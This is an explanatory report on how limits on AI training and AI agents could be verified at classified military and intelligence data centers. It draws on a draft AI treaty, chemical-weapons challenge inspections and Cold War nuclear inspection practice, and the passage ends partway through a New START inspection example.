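# Verifying limits on AI development at classified military and intelligence sites

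## What inspectors would check, and what the site must hide

Arms control verification means checking whether states keep the limits they have accepted. Researchers have proposed international limits on artificial intelligence (AI). Any such limit would have to cover military and intelligence data centers, because a state could otherwise evade it by moving the forbidden work there. These are also the sites where a state has the most to lose by letting foreigners in. No known AI treaty provides for such inspections. Evidence on how they might work comes from chemical and nuclear treaties, laboratory tests, and published designs that rival states have not yet used on each other.

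The inspected state runs the site and must show that it complies. The inspectors act for the other parties or for a treaty body. Technical papers call the state the prover, and the inspectors and their equipment the verifier. The inspectors might have to check compliance with a ban on training AI models above a set amount of computation, a ban on deploying AI agents, or both.

### Training, inference and agents

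A modern AI model consists of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with an input to produce an output. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Training is the computation that sets or changes the weights. The computer runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this across trillions of words of text. Developers call the first long run pre-training and any later run that adapts the resulting model post-training.

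Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs without changing its weights. An agent is a model run in a loop with little human direction. The model receives a goal and outputs an action, such as a search or a command. Other software carries out the action and returns the result to the model as its next input. All of this is ordinary inference, and the chips do the same arithmetic whether an answer goes to an analyst's screen or to a program that acts on it. People also disagree about when a chatbot with tools counts as an agent.

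The amount of training is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of numbers with fractional parts. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), and inference takes about two. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 2.4 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2.4 × 10^12), or 10^24 FLOP.

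Only specialised hardware can do that much arithmetic in a useful time. An AI chip is a processor built to do a great many arithmetic operations at once. A server holds several of these chips, and a cluster is a group of servers connected by a network fast enough for all of them to work on one model.

### The thresholds in a draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed training limit. It dates from November 2025 and comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours a long international halt to work on superintelligence. The agreement would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training above 10^23 FLOP, with post-training defined to include any further work on a model that existed before the treaty. A state would have to report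 any run above 10^22 FLOP beforehand and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility. The FLOP count is the number of operations actually performed or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit number format, whichever is higher, so a state gains nothing by switching to a coarser format. The ban binds each state party and every entity in its jurisdiction, which on a plain reading includes a defence ministry.

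Scher and colleagues call these numbers best guesses. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit computation, which can be defined and measured. The main ceiling is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that they place near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times what the treaty would allow.

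Scher and colleagues' text concentrates on training and leaves inference on existing models largely free. They concede that this would not be enough once somebody had trained a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running. Governments would then need to control inference too, which they expect would require more invasive measures. A ban on agents would be a control on inference, so it would also need such measures.

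### The reference site

An imaginary defence computing hall, the reference site, gives these quantities a scale. It holds 10,000 AI chips in 1,250 servers, eight to a server, and each chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so the calculation assumes that they achieve 40 percent of the peak:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second

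10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days

| Size of the training run | Place in the MIRI draft | Time at the reference site |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Reporting and approval begin | About 42 minutes |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ceiling for post-training | About 7 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ceiling for any training run | About 2.9 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | Ten times the ceiling | About 29 days |

These are round figures for an older generation of chips. The H100, a processor from the American company NVIDIA that the MIRI draft uses as its reference chip, performs 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format, almost exactly the speed assumed here. A hall full of newer chips would reach every threshold sooner, as would a hall that used its chips more efficiently. At 50 percent of peak speed, which Scher and colleagues assume in a cost estimate, 10^24 FLOP takes 2.3 days.

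A run that breaks the ban could start and finish between two weekly visits. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspection teams should be able to reach any large cluster within 12 hours of an international airport, but the reference site performs 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP in 12 hours, well above the ceiling for post-training. Inspectors therefore need a trustworthy record of what the chips did between visits, because observing them on the day of a visit cannot establish this.

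The problem will probably get worse over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. If that held for two years, the reference site could match the model that now takes it 2.9 days to train in under eight hours, using about 10^23 FLOP. The treaty would have to keep lowering its ceilings to maintain the same limit on ability, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller runs.

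### Where talks between the United States and China stand

The United States and China, whose consent such a treaty would need most, are discussing AI but not how to verify limits on it at classified sites. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) treats both as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other. Neither includes any means of enforcement or verification.

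US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had a modest agenda for the next round of AI talks with China, in Shenzhen in November: safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models and a direct line for AI emergencies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). Daily Sabah's *Chip tensions loom over Trump-Xi summit amid AI safety push* cited people familiar with the talks who said the line had been under discussion since September and was still not operational just before the summit.

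Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person taking part, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The subject of this understanding is close to a limit on military agents. The two countries adopted the same principle for the use of nuclear weapons in 2024, and the new understanding extends it to AI in general. Its standing is weak, though, because no written statement released after the talks includes it, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out, and by 28 November neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of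 military AI*.

The topics that officials have described for the dialogue do not include verification. The closest is the exchange of methods for testing models, which would not show either state what the other runs at its military sites. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Secrecy complicates even the emergency line. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

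### What armed forces run on classified networks

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the War Department, announced in *Classified Networks AI Agreements* (1 May 2026) that eight companies would deploy their AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover network environments at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 handles information classified up to secret and level 7 handles highly restricted data, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). The department said the systems would be used for warfighting, intelligence and enterprise operations (roughly, its office work). It expected them to combine data, improve understanding of a situation and support commanders' decisions.

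The department also said that more than 1.3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, in five months and had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. It did not say whether any of those agents ran on classified networks, so the figures show how readily a large military adopts agents but do not establish how much secret sites use them.

The public record on other uses is thinner. War on the Rocks lists intelligence analysis, targeting recommendations, command and control, and autonomous manoeuvre among the areas where AI may give armed forces an advantage. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that China's People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act faster than its adversaries.

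Nearly all of this work is inference, some of it by agents. The May release concerns the deployment of models that companies have already built, and it mentions no large training runs on classified networks. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet, but warned that this could change as governments grasped what was at stake. If they are right, most military data halls may not be doing large training runs anyway, so a ban on such runs would mainly require a defence ministry to prove that none were happening. A ban on agents would be more disruptive, because the US military, for one, is expanding its use of them as fast as it can.

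The department would probably also resist foreign inspectors' questions about how it uses AI, since it has already quarrelled with an American supplier over the subject. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) reported that the May agreements followed a contract dispute between the department and the AI company Anthropic over ethical constraints on AI in warfare and national surveillance.

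### What the site must protect

The weights are the most obvious secret. Anyone who copies them has the model without the cost of training it, and can search it for inputs that make it fail. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. A leak of the training data can be worse. A model adapted to military work may have been trained on intercepted messages, satellite images or the recorded signatures of enemy submarines, and a rival could learn from that data what the state has collected and how.

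Prompts, the inputs that people and programs send to a model, show what analysts currently want to know about, such as a particular port, general or shipment. Even a general description of the missions that the hall supports is sensitive. A list of the sensors, databases and weapons connected to a model would reveal much about war plans, even to someone who saw none of the prompts.

The site also has secrets besides content. A rival who knew the number, type and maximum performance of its chips could estimate how much AI the state could bring to a conflict. Outages show when the hall has less computing power, and a long wait for repairs suggests that the state is short of spare chips. The timing of work may reveal the most. If inference at the reference site doubled at three in the morning for several nights running, an observer who knew only this might guess that an operation was near.

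The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would require states to disclose much of this. Each state would register the location, type, quantity and interconnections of its large clusters, and update the register at least every 90 days. For a training run above 10^22 FLOP, it would have to show the treaty body all training code and data, and hand over copies of the model on request. The treaty body would then share information about declared runs with the United States and China. The draft includes safeguards such as supervised access, logs of who saw what, and a ban on inspectors taking storage devices or data out of the building, and it mentions classified data among the things these should protect. But such rules suit a commercial laboratory better than an intelligence agency, because an inspector who has read a list of targets can still remember it after leaving.

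The total computation used in a training run is the number of chips, times the speed of each chip, times the share of that speed they achieve, times the hours they run. An inspector who could measure all four would also learn the site's capacity, outages and working schedule. To check a ban on agents, inspectors would want to know what information the models receive, what they may act on and who approves their actions, and the answers would expose prompts and missions.

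Letting inspectors see more helps them tell a compliant site from a cheating one, but it also reveals more that a rival could use against the inspected state. This trade-off between transparency and security is central to how the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why arms control is rare.

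## Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

To balance transparency and security, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors go to any site in a member state, including military sites, but lets that state negotiate what they see there. The treaty took effect in 1997, has 193 member states, and bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the inspections. A Director-General heads its permanent staff, and 41 member states sit on its Executive Council.

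Most OPCW inspections are routine visits to sites that states have declared, such as chemical plants. A member that suspects another of a breach can request a challenge inspection, which can take place anywhere, including at a site the suspected state has never declared. The rules are in Article IX of the treaty (*Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) and Part X of its Verification Annex (*Part X. Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists). No state is known to have ever requested a challenge inspection, so these texts show only what should happen. The closest experience comes from practice inspections that governments have held at their own sites.

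### From the request to the inspectors' arrival

A state that suspects another of violating the convention can start by asking for an explanation. If it asks through the Executive Council, the suspected state has 10 days to answer. The accuser can then ask for more detail, which may lead to a report by a group of experts. If it is still not satisfied, it can ask for a special session of the Council. None of these steps is required before requesting a challenge inspection. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) records a workshop at which 28 experts from eight countries worked through a fictional inspection. The experts thought many governments would take a sudden inspection request as an insult, but that asking questions first would warn the suspected state, which might then remove the evidence.

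The request goes to the Council and the Director-General at the same time. It must specify the state to be inspected, the airport or other point of entry, the size and type of the site, the suspected breach and the information behind the suspicion. The treaty sets no standard of proof, and the workshop's experts thought the accusing state could keep its intelligence sources secret. The accusing state can also withhold the exact location until shortly before the inspectors travel.

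The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope, and only if three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) agree. No member has a veto, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Because the threshold counts every member, an absence or abstention has the same effect as a vote to go ahead. The inspection proceeds if at least 11 members do not vote to stop it, counting the two states in dispute if they sit on the Council.

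The Director-General chooses the team from a list of OPCW inspectors and may not include nationals of the accusing state or the inspected state. The accusing state may send an observer, who can be one of its own nationals. The inspected state can turn the observer away, but the final report must record that it did.

The Director-General must identify the inspection site to the inspected state at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the point of entry. A guilty state may have more warning. The workshop's experts expected it to hear of the request from a Council member, and it would already know where the breach was.

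### The perimeter and the exits

The accuser proposes a line around the site, called the requested perimeter. It must run at least 10 metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. The inspected state has 24 hours from the inspectors' arrival to accept this line or propose another, which must enclose the whole requested area. A wider perimeter can help the inspected state, as Tucker's experts noted, because it keeps the inspectors further from sensitive buildings while they wait outside and leaves more places to hide things.

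The inspected state must bring the inspectors to the perimeter within 36 hours of their arrival in the country, even if the two sides have not agreed on where the perimeter lies. The inspectors may use their own positioning equipment to check that they are in the right place. If the two sides still disagree after another 72 hours, the perimeter proposed by the state becomes final.

During this wait, someone could move evidence off the site. No later than 12 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country, the inspected state must therefore start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. According to Tucker, the OPCW considered this self-monitoring "utterly lacking in credibility". Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they log, photograph and film the exit traffic themselves, and they can inspect departing vehicles within limits they negotiate with the state. They may also take air,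 soil, wipe and effluent samples in a band up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter.

Inspectors may not search people or private cars leaving the site. During one trial inspection at a commercial chemical plant, dozens of vehicles drove out at a change of shift, and the inspectors could only concentrate on tankers and large trucks carrying drums. This exemption is a modest weakness when the evidence is tonnes of chemicals, but it would be a serious one if the evidence were a model's weights, which fit on a drive small enough to carry in a pocket.

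### Entry, time limit and report

Before the inspectors go in, the site's staff brief them on safety and layout and give them a scale map. The inspected state can point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the accusation. The inspectors then write an initial plan of the places they want to visit.

The state must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, and the inspection may last no more than 84 hours unless the state agrees to extend it. With the minimum 12 hours' notice before they arrive, a state can have 120 hours, or five days, to prepare.

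Inspections move faster at sites the state has already declared. The inspectors must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of arriving in the country, and the perimeter on file normally applies, which leaves little to dispute. At declared weapons stores, former weapons factories and certain chemical plants, inspectors enter after a briefing and discussion of the plan that may take no more than three hours. At declared laboratories and test sites built or used mainly to develop chemical weapons, the state has 12 hours to negotiate before access begins.

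| Latest time after the inspectors arrive in the country | Undeclared site | Declared development laboratory or test site | Declared weapons store, weapons factory or chemical plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| They reach the perimeter | 36 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| They enter the site | 108 hours | 36 hours | 27 hours |
| The inspection ends, without an extension | 192 hours | 120 hours | 111 hours |

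Declaring a site beforehand can cut the longest possible wait by up to three-quarters. Some declared sites also have a facility agreement with the OPCW that sets in advance where inspectors may go, and inspectors have unimpeded access within those boundaries.

The Convention requires access to an undeclared site "as soon as possible", and within 108 hours at most. According to Tucker, the US Department of Defense regarded the full 108 hours as an absolute right, but others disputed this. In the workshop's invented case, the state used all 108 hours and then told the workers to stay at home, so the inspectors could interview only the site manager. The case shows how much a state could obstruct an inspection while claiming to follow the rules, but the organisers wrote it to provoke discussion, so it is not evidence of how a real state would behave.

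The inspectors send the Director-General a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their base. Within 20 days of the end of the inspection, the inspected state receives a draft of the final report and can mark confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons that it wants kept inside the OPCW. The staff decide whether to make these changes and accept them where they can. The final report is due within 30 days of the end of the inspection. It contains the inspectors' factual findings and their assessment of how much access and cooperation they received. It goes to every member state, so the other members learn of any obstruction.

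The Executive Council judges whether there was a breach, whether the request fell within the treaty's scope and whether the requesting state abused its right to request an inspection. If it finds abuse, it can consider making that state pay some of the inspection's cost.

### Managed access

Under the managed access rules in paragraphs 38 to 50 of Part X, the inspectors and the inspected state negotiate how much the inspectors see in each place. The state must allow the greatest degree of access it can, taking into account any constitutional limits on searches and seizures and any protection of property rights. It may take measures necessary to protect national security, but it may not use them to conceal a breach. If it gives less than full access to places, activities or information, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way. These paragraphs do not allow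 a state to refuse an inspection altogether, but a US statute allows the president to do so on national security grounds.

The inspected state's staff may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover displays, stores and equipment, log off computers and switch off instruments that show data. The state may have the inspectors choose at random a set number or percentage of buildings, or of rooms inside a sensitive building, instead of entering all of them. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. It may also limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the treaty's three lists, called Schedules, or their breakdown products. The treaty's list of measures is not exhaustive, and the two sides can agree on others.

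The state must make every reasonable effort to show that anything left covered or closed is unrelated to the suspected breach. It might lift part of a cover or let the inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors should begin with the least intrusive methods they consider acceptable, and they may not look for or write down information that is clearly unrelated to the accusation. They also may not keep anything they collect that later proves irrelevant.

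The limit on chemical analysis shows how this protection can weaken an inspection. In 2002 the OPCW's portable laboratory used a gas chromatograph and mass spectrometer, an instrument that separates the chemicals in a sample and identifies each from its fragments. According to Tucker, the instrument's software had five levels of "blinding", each of which withheld more of the result. At the strictest level the analyst learned only whether the sample contained a chemical from Schedule 1, the treaty's most tightly controlled list. The analyst could not tell which chemical, whether the match was exact or partial, or whether the machine was working properly. The software also did not report unlisted chemicals, so a new nerve agent would have gone undetected unless the sample went to an outside laboratory. The workshop's experts preferred to drop the blinding and carry out the full analysis in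 front of the inspected state's officials.

Nobody at the site has the authority to settle a dispute about access. Part X gives the state a right to take protective measures, but it also leaves the extent of access to negotiation, and the workshop's experts concluded that a state could use a particular technique only if the inspectors agreed. The experts also warned against treating managed access as a cure-all. The state requests it, the inspectors gain little from it, and they become suspicious when a state asks for too much. If the talks fail, the inspectors can only report what the state did not let them see.

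### A secret room in a military laboratory

Suppose one state accuses another of making nerve agent in an undeclared military laboratory with 15 rooms. The accusation is false, but engineers in one of the rooms are testing a secret missile guidance system. In the days before the inspectors enter, staff remove the papers from that room, cover the guidance system and log off the computers.

The state might then offer random selection. In the workshop's invented case the inspectors could enter 5 of a laboratory's 15 rooms, which they picked by room number. That would suit neither side here. The secret room has a one in three chance of being among the five, so the state cannot rely on the draw to protect it. And if one room really did contain nerve agent, the inspectors would miss it two times out of three. They would do better against a larger operation. If three rooms were involved, the chance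 of picking at least one of them would be

1 − (10/15 × 9/14 × 8/13) ≈ 0.74

or about 74 percent.

Random selection works best when the spaces look alike from outside and serve the same purpose, such as a row of storage bunkers. Some of Tucker's experts thought it was the wrong method for a laboratory. Several said that the inspectors in the hypothetical case should first have walked through the whole building with the doors open and then chosen five rooms to examine closely. On the way out, the team leader noticed what looked like a high-security area and asked to see it. The officials refused because it had not been randomly selected, which would have left a real team suspicious of that area in particular.

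The missile laboratory's managers could go further and let one inspector into the secret room while the others wait outside. Making nerve agent takes reaction vessels, ventilated cabinets to protect the workers, exhaust filters and some way to treat the waste, and the inspector could look for all of these without seeing what is under the cover. The staff would lift one corner of the cover to show that there are electronics underneath. The inspector would take wipe samples from the floor and the air duct, and the analysis would report any listed chemicals and nothing else. Other members of the team would check whether the building's purchase and waste records fit the work that the staff describe.

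Inspectors have to choose their samples with care. The OPCW estimated in 2002 that a team could analyse five to seven samples on site during a challenge inspection. To be sure of having the results before it left, the team had to collect the samples at least 48 hours before the end, which means in the first 36 of the inspection's 84 hours.

By the end, the inspectors have good grounds to believe that the room is not a working nerve agent laboratory, and they have learned only that the secret is electronic and roughly how big it is. They cannot rule out that somebody made a few grams of agent there a year ago and cleaned up well. The method works because making nerve agent requires things that testing a missile part does not, and an inspector can check for them while the missile part stays covered. Inspectors cannot check a row of servers this way, because the same machines can do permitted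 or forbidden work.

### What practice inspections found

Britain began testing these ideas before the treaty existed. In June 1989 William Waldegrave, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament about a programme of trial inspections at military facilities and said that, as far as the government knew, no other country had done such work (Hansard, 1989). The Ministry of Defence said the aim was to find out whether Britain could demonstrate compliance while protecting its legitimate security interests, particularly at sensitive sites (Hansard, 1990). The government presented its analysis to the treaty negotiators in Geneva in July 1990. By February 1991 the negotiators also had a report on two joint German and British exercises (CBW Events, *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations*).

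John Walker of the British Foreign Office summed up the lessons from exercises at government facilities for Tucker's workshop. His main conclusion was that a state can offer some form of access to any building, however sensitive, provided that staff prepare the site carefully and limit what inspectors can see. He advised hosts to be open wherever they had nothing to protect, because this made inspectors more willing to believe them elsewhere. If hosts did not know the answer to a question, they should find out rather than guess. In some trials, hosts were so helpful that inspectors felt they were being led and became suspicious. Walker advised inspectors to compare what staff told them with the site's records and to ask about any discrepancies.

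One British exercise tested the risk of spying more directly. The person playing the accusing state's observer had a list of secrets to find out. The hosts protected their secrets by confining the observer to a small room for the whole inspection, but the observer then called a press conference and accused them of hiding essential information. The workshop's experts concluded that a state should let the observer see enough to vouch for the inspectors' work.

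By 2002 Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States had held their own exercises, some with OPCW staff taking part, which exposed more ordinary problems. At a mock inspection in Brazil, none of the inspectors spoke Portuguese, and those who spoke Spanish understood about three-quarters of what they heard. The opening briefings at American military sites were among the worst, because the hosts tended to tell the inspectors as little as possible. The teams in all these trials had only about ten members, while the workshop's hypothetical inspection of a chemical complex with about 50 structures called for 30.

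Walker's conclusion is the best evidence that a military site can admit inspectors without giving up its secrets, but it comes from a government that was testing its own procedures at its own sites and wanted the treaty to succeed. The trials' aims, as the Ministry of Defence described them to Parliament, did not include finding out how often inspectors would catch a host that was hiding a violation. The trials are therefore better evidence that a site can protect its secrets during an inspection than that inspectors would detect a violation.

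### Why no state has requested one

As of July 2025, no member had requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect, according to the OPCW Director-General's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Nothing public suggests that any state has requested one since.

States have accused each other of violating the convention without requesting challenge inspections. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the treaty, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, called challenge inspections "a flexible and indispensable tool" that January, but his government did not request one. In April 2018 the United States and its allies bombed sites in Syria after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection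 Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have asked for an inspection instead.

The most recent case is Russia. Other states have made serious accusations against it, but they have kept to questions, statements and calls for other kinds of investigation, and have not requested a challenge inspection. In October 2021, after the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, 45 countries sent Russia questions that it had 10 days to answer (Hennop, 2021). In March 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and Britain asked Russia for clarification through the Executive Council. Russia responded eight days later, and France wrote to the Council about the matter again in May (OPCW, *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524*, 2026). Germany told the Council that Russia had developed a second, undeclared chemical weapons programme (Germany,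 2026). The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, called for an OPCW investigation inside Russia (FDD, 2026). In November 2026 Britain asked member states to let the OPCW identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Ukraine (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, 2026).

One reason is that inspectors might find nothing. The negotiators had large factories and stockpiles in mind, which are hard to hide. Experts told RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, that any Russian production of nerve agents would probably be small and easy to conceal. An accuser would have to be certain that inspectors would find something, because finding nothing would damage the accuser's credibility and perhaps the OPCW's.

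Tucker's workshop pointed to other reasons. Inspectors need fairly precise information to know where to look, but governments do not like to reveal what their spies and satellites have found, and anything they share with the Council is likely to leak. The accused state might also retaliate by demanding an inspection of one of the accuser's sites.

States have also found other ways to investigate. According to the OPCW, its staff have carried out special missions in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and Britain over the past decade. Most of these missions went to countries that had asked for help. The missions could establish that someone had used a poison, but they did not require the suspected state to open a laboratory to inspectors.

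The OPCW trains its inspectors for challenge inspections and keeps equipment ready, but there are also practical obstacles. By May 2025, 51 member states had not designated a point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies a team could use. Another 20 had not replied about visas for inspectors or had sent incomplete information. The OPCW still wants more agreements with governments for aircraft at short notice. Inspectors' posts normally last no more than seven years, which makes it hard to keep people with the right experience. Since November 2024, however, the OPCW has been able to rehire former inspectors.

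Challenge inspections may have deterred some breaches by being available, but nobody can measure that. The experts at the 2002 workshop, held five years after the treaty took effect, had already concluded that nobody could still call these inspections a normal part of how it worked. They thought one or two a year would be good for the treaty, because states would come to treat them as ordinary. Some wanted to lower the level of suspicion needed to request one, but they expected many member states to object.

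## Counting and measuring secret weapons under nuclear treaties

The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces hundreds of times, whereas no state has tried a chemical challenge inspection. Officers from each country went onto the other's working missile bases and counted weapons whose design stayed secret. In the first three years of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, each side used its full quota of 60 short-notice inspections, according to FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*. The later START I and New START treaties adapted the same methods to long-range weapons.

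| Treaty | In force | What it limited | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | Banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | At first 20 a year at short notice, plus permanent monitoring at one factory in each country |
| START I | 1994–2009 | 6,000 warheads, under agreed counting rules, on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Nine types, plus permanent monitoring at factories |
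| New START | 2011–2026 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers | 10 a year at bases with deployed weapons, 8 a year at other sites |

### Declarations and spot checks

Under New START, inspectors already knew what a base was supposed to contain, because the two governments had exchanged databases of their missiles, bombers, launchers and bases, along with scale diagrams of each site. Each side also used its own technology to put a permanent identifier on every missile and heavy bomber, which the other side's inspectors could read during a visit. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that each government had to report when it moved a missile or bomber. If inspectors found a missile that was unlisted or listed at another base, they had evidence of a breach without counting the whole force.

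Quotas kept the burden tolerable. New START allowed ten "Type One" inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons and eight "Type Two" inspections at sites with only non-deployed ones, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group. The inspectors chose the base and then the missile. Suppose a state secretly put extra warheads on 5 percent of its missiles and the inspectors picked one missile at random on each Type One visit. Their chance of finding at least one overloaded missile would be

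1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40 in one year

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92 in five years

These odds would not apply to extra missiles kept at a site the state had never declared. New START's inspectors could visit only declared or formerly declared facilities, so each government relied on satellites and other intelligence to search for missiles elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes a verifiable treaty as a set of overlapping provisions that make cheating harder, raise its cost or speed its detection.

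Critics thought New START's verification measures were inadequate. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* listed nine types of inspection under START I, including visits to suspect sites, and argued that only two of the older treaty's main verification provisions had survived relatively intact. But each New START visit could establish more, because inspectors checked the actual number of warheads on a missile. Under START I, they checked only that the number did not exceed the maximum assigned to that type of missile.

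### Monitoring a factory gate

The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the slightly larger SS-25, which also travels on a truck. The factory at Votkinsk had made both, so American inspectors had to make sure that no SS-20 left the plant inside an SS-25's launch canister, as The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* recounts. They lived beside the factory and checked what came out, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah.

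The United States and the Soviet Union set out the inspection equipment and its use in their *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions* of December 1989. At Votkinsk, infrared beams measured the size of departing vehicles, scales weighed them, cameras recorded them, and traffic lights and barriers let only one road vehicle into the checking area at a time. The inspectors also had an X-ray machine powerful enough to image the contents of missile canisters on railcars.

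A full X-ray would have revealed far more about the SS-25 than the inspectors needed, so the agreement limited what they could image. Soviet staff fixed two markers to the outside of the railcar. The inspectors switched on the beam when the first marker reached the sensor and switched it off at the second. They also set the height of the detectors using Soviet data, so the image covered only an agreed part of the missile. Each pixel corresponded to 7.2 millimetres. Soviet staff could measure the beam with their own instruments, and the inspectors had to tell them before switching it on.

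The agreement also let the railcar leave without a scan if the inspectors could not repair a broken machine within four hours, unless the Soviet side or an event beyond anyone's control had caused the fault. This gave the inspectors a reason to keep their equipment working and prevented the Soviet side from benefiting if it broke the machine.

START I kept gate monitoring and added rules for covered cargo. Under the US State Department's *Annex 1 to the Inspection Protocol START Treaty*, staff removed part of a cover, or all of it if necessary, until inspectors could see whether the treaty limited the object underneath. The US State Department's *Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol START Treaty* listed data authentication devices for the perimeter cameras, to help inspectors tell whether anyone had altered the pictures. New START dropped permanent monitoring and instead required each side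 to give notice 48 hours before a new solid-fuel missile left its factory.

### Telling an SS-25 from an SS-20

The Soviet Union planned to turn some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, and the Americans worried that a sealed canister on an SS-25 launcher might hide an SS-20. An SS-20 carried three warheads, while an SS-25 carried one. Plutonium in a warhead constantly emits neutrons, and fast neutrons pass through a missile canister, so inspectors could detect the difference from outside.

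In the summer of 1989 an American team visited one base for each type of missile to record benchmarks. The team measured two missiles of each type in their canisters, at points on a horizontal plane four metres square. It then picked one canister of each type, and Soviet staff opened it and confirmed that it held the right missile. Both sides signed the results and kept copies.

On later inspections, the team took readings at up to ten of the same points and at up to four more along the top of the canister. They took at least two readings at each point and averaged the two closest, which had to agree within 30 percent. The missile passed if every average was within 50 percent of the SS-25 benchmark for that point. Otherwise, the Soviet staff had to open the canister.

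They also had to open one canister of the inspectors' choice after every set of measurements, even if all had passed. This was sensible because the neutron test responded to the warheads and could not identify the missile beneath them. An SS-20 fitted with a single warhead might have passed. At a base with nine canisters, the inspectors would have had a one in nine chance of choosing the one that held it.

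### One New START inspection

While New START inspections were running, the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* set the rules for an American team checking a missile in a Russian silo. The team leader had to name the base to be inspected within four hours of landing in Russia. Within an hour after that, the base had to stop anything that could change the count. Its staff could not take out missiles or closed vehicles large enough to hold one, open closed silo doors, or begin work on any warheads.

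The inspectors reach the base within 24 hours of naming it. Russian officers state how many warheads each missile there carries, and the inspectors choose a missile only after that, for example one with three declared warheads.

The inspectors first confirm that they are at the right silo. Russia supplies the satellite navigation receivers, so it need not worry that an American device is secretly recording something else. To guard against tampering, the inspectors have already tested two receivers near the airport, at two reference points, one chosen by each side, and sealed them in a case. At the silo they check the seal and take a reading, which must normally match the declared position to within 12 seconds of arc, or about 370 metres north to south.

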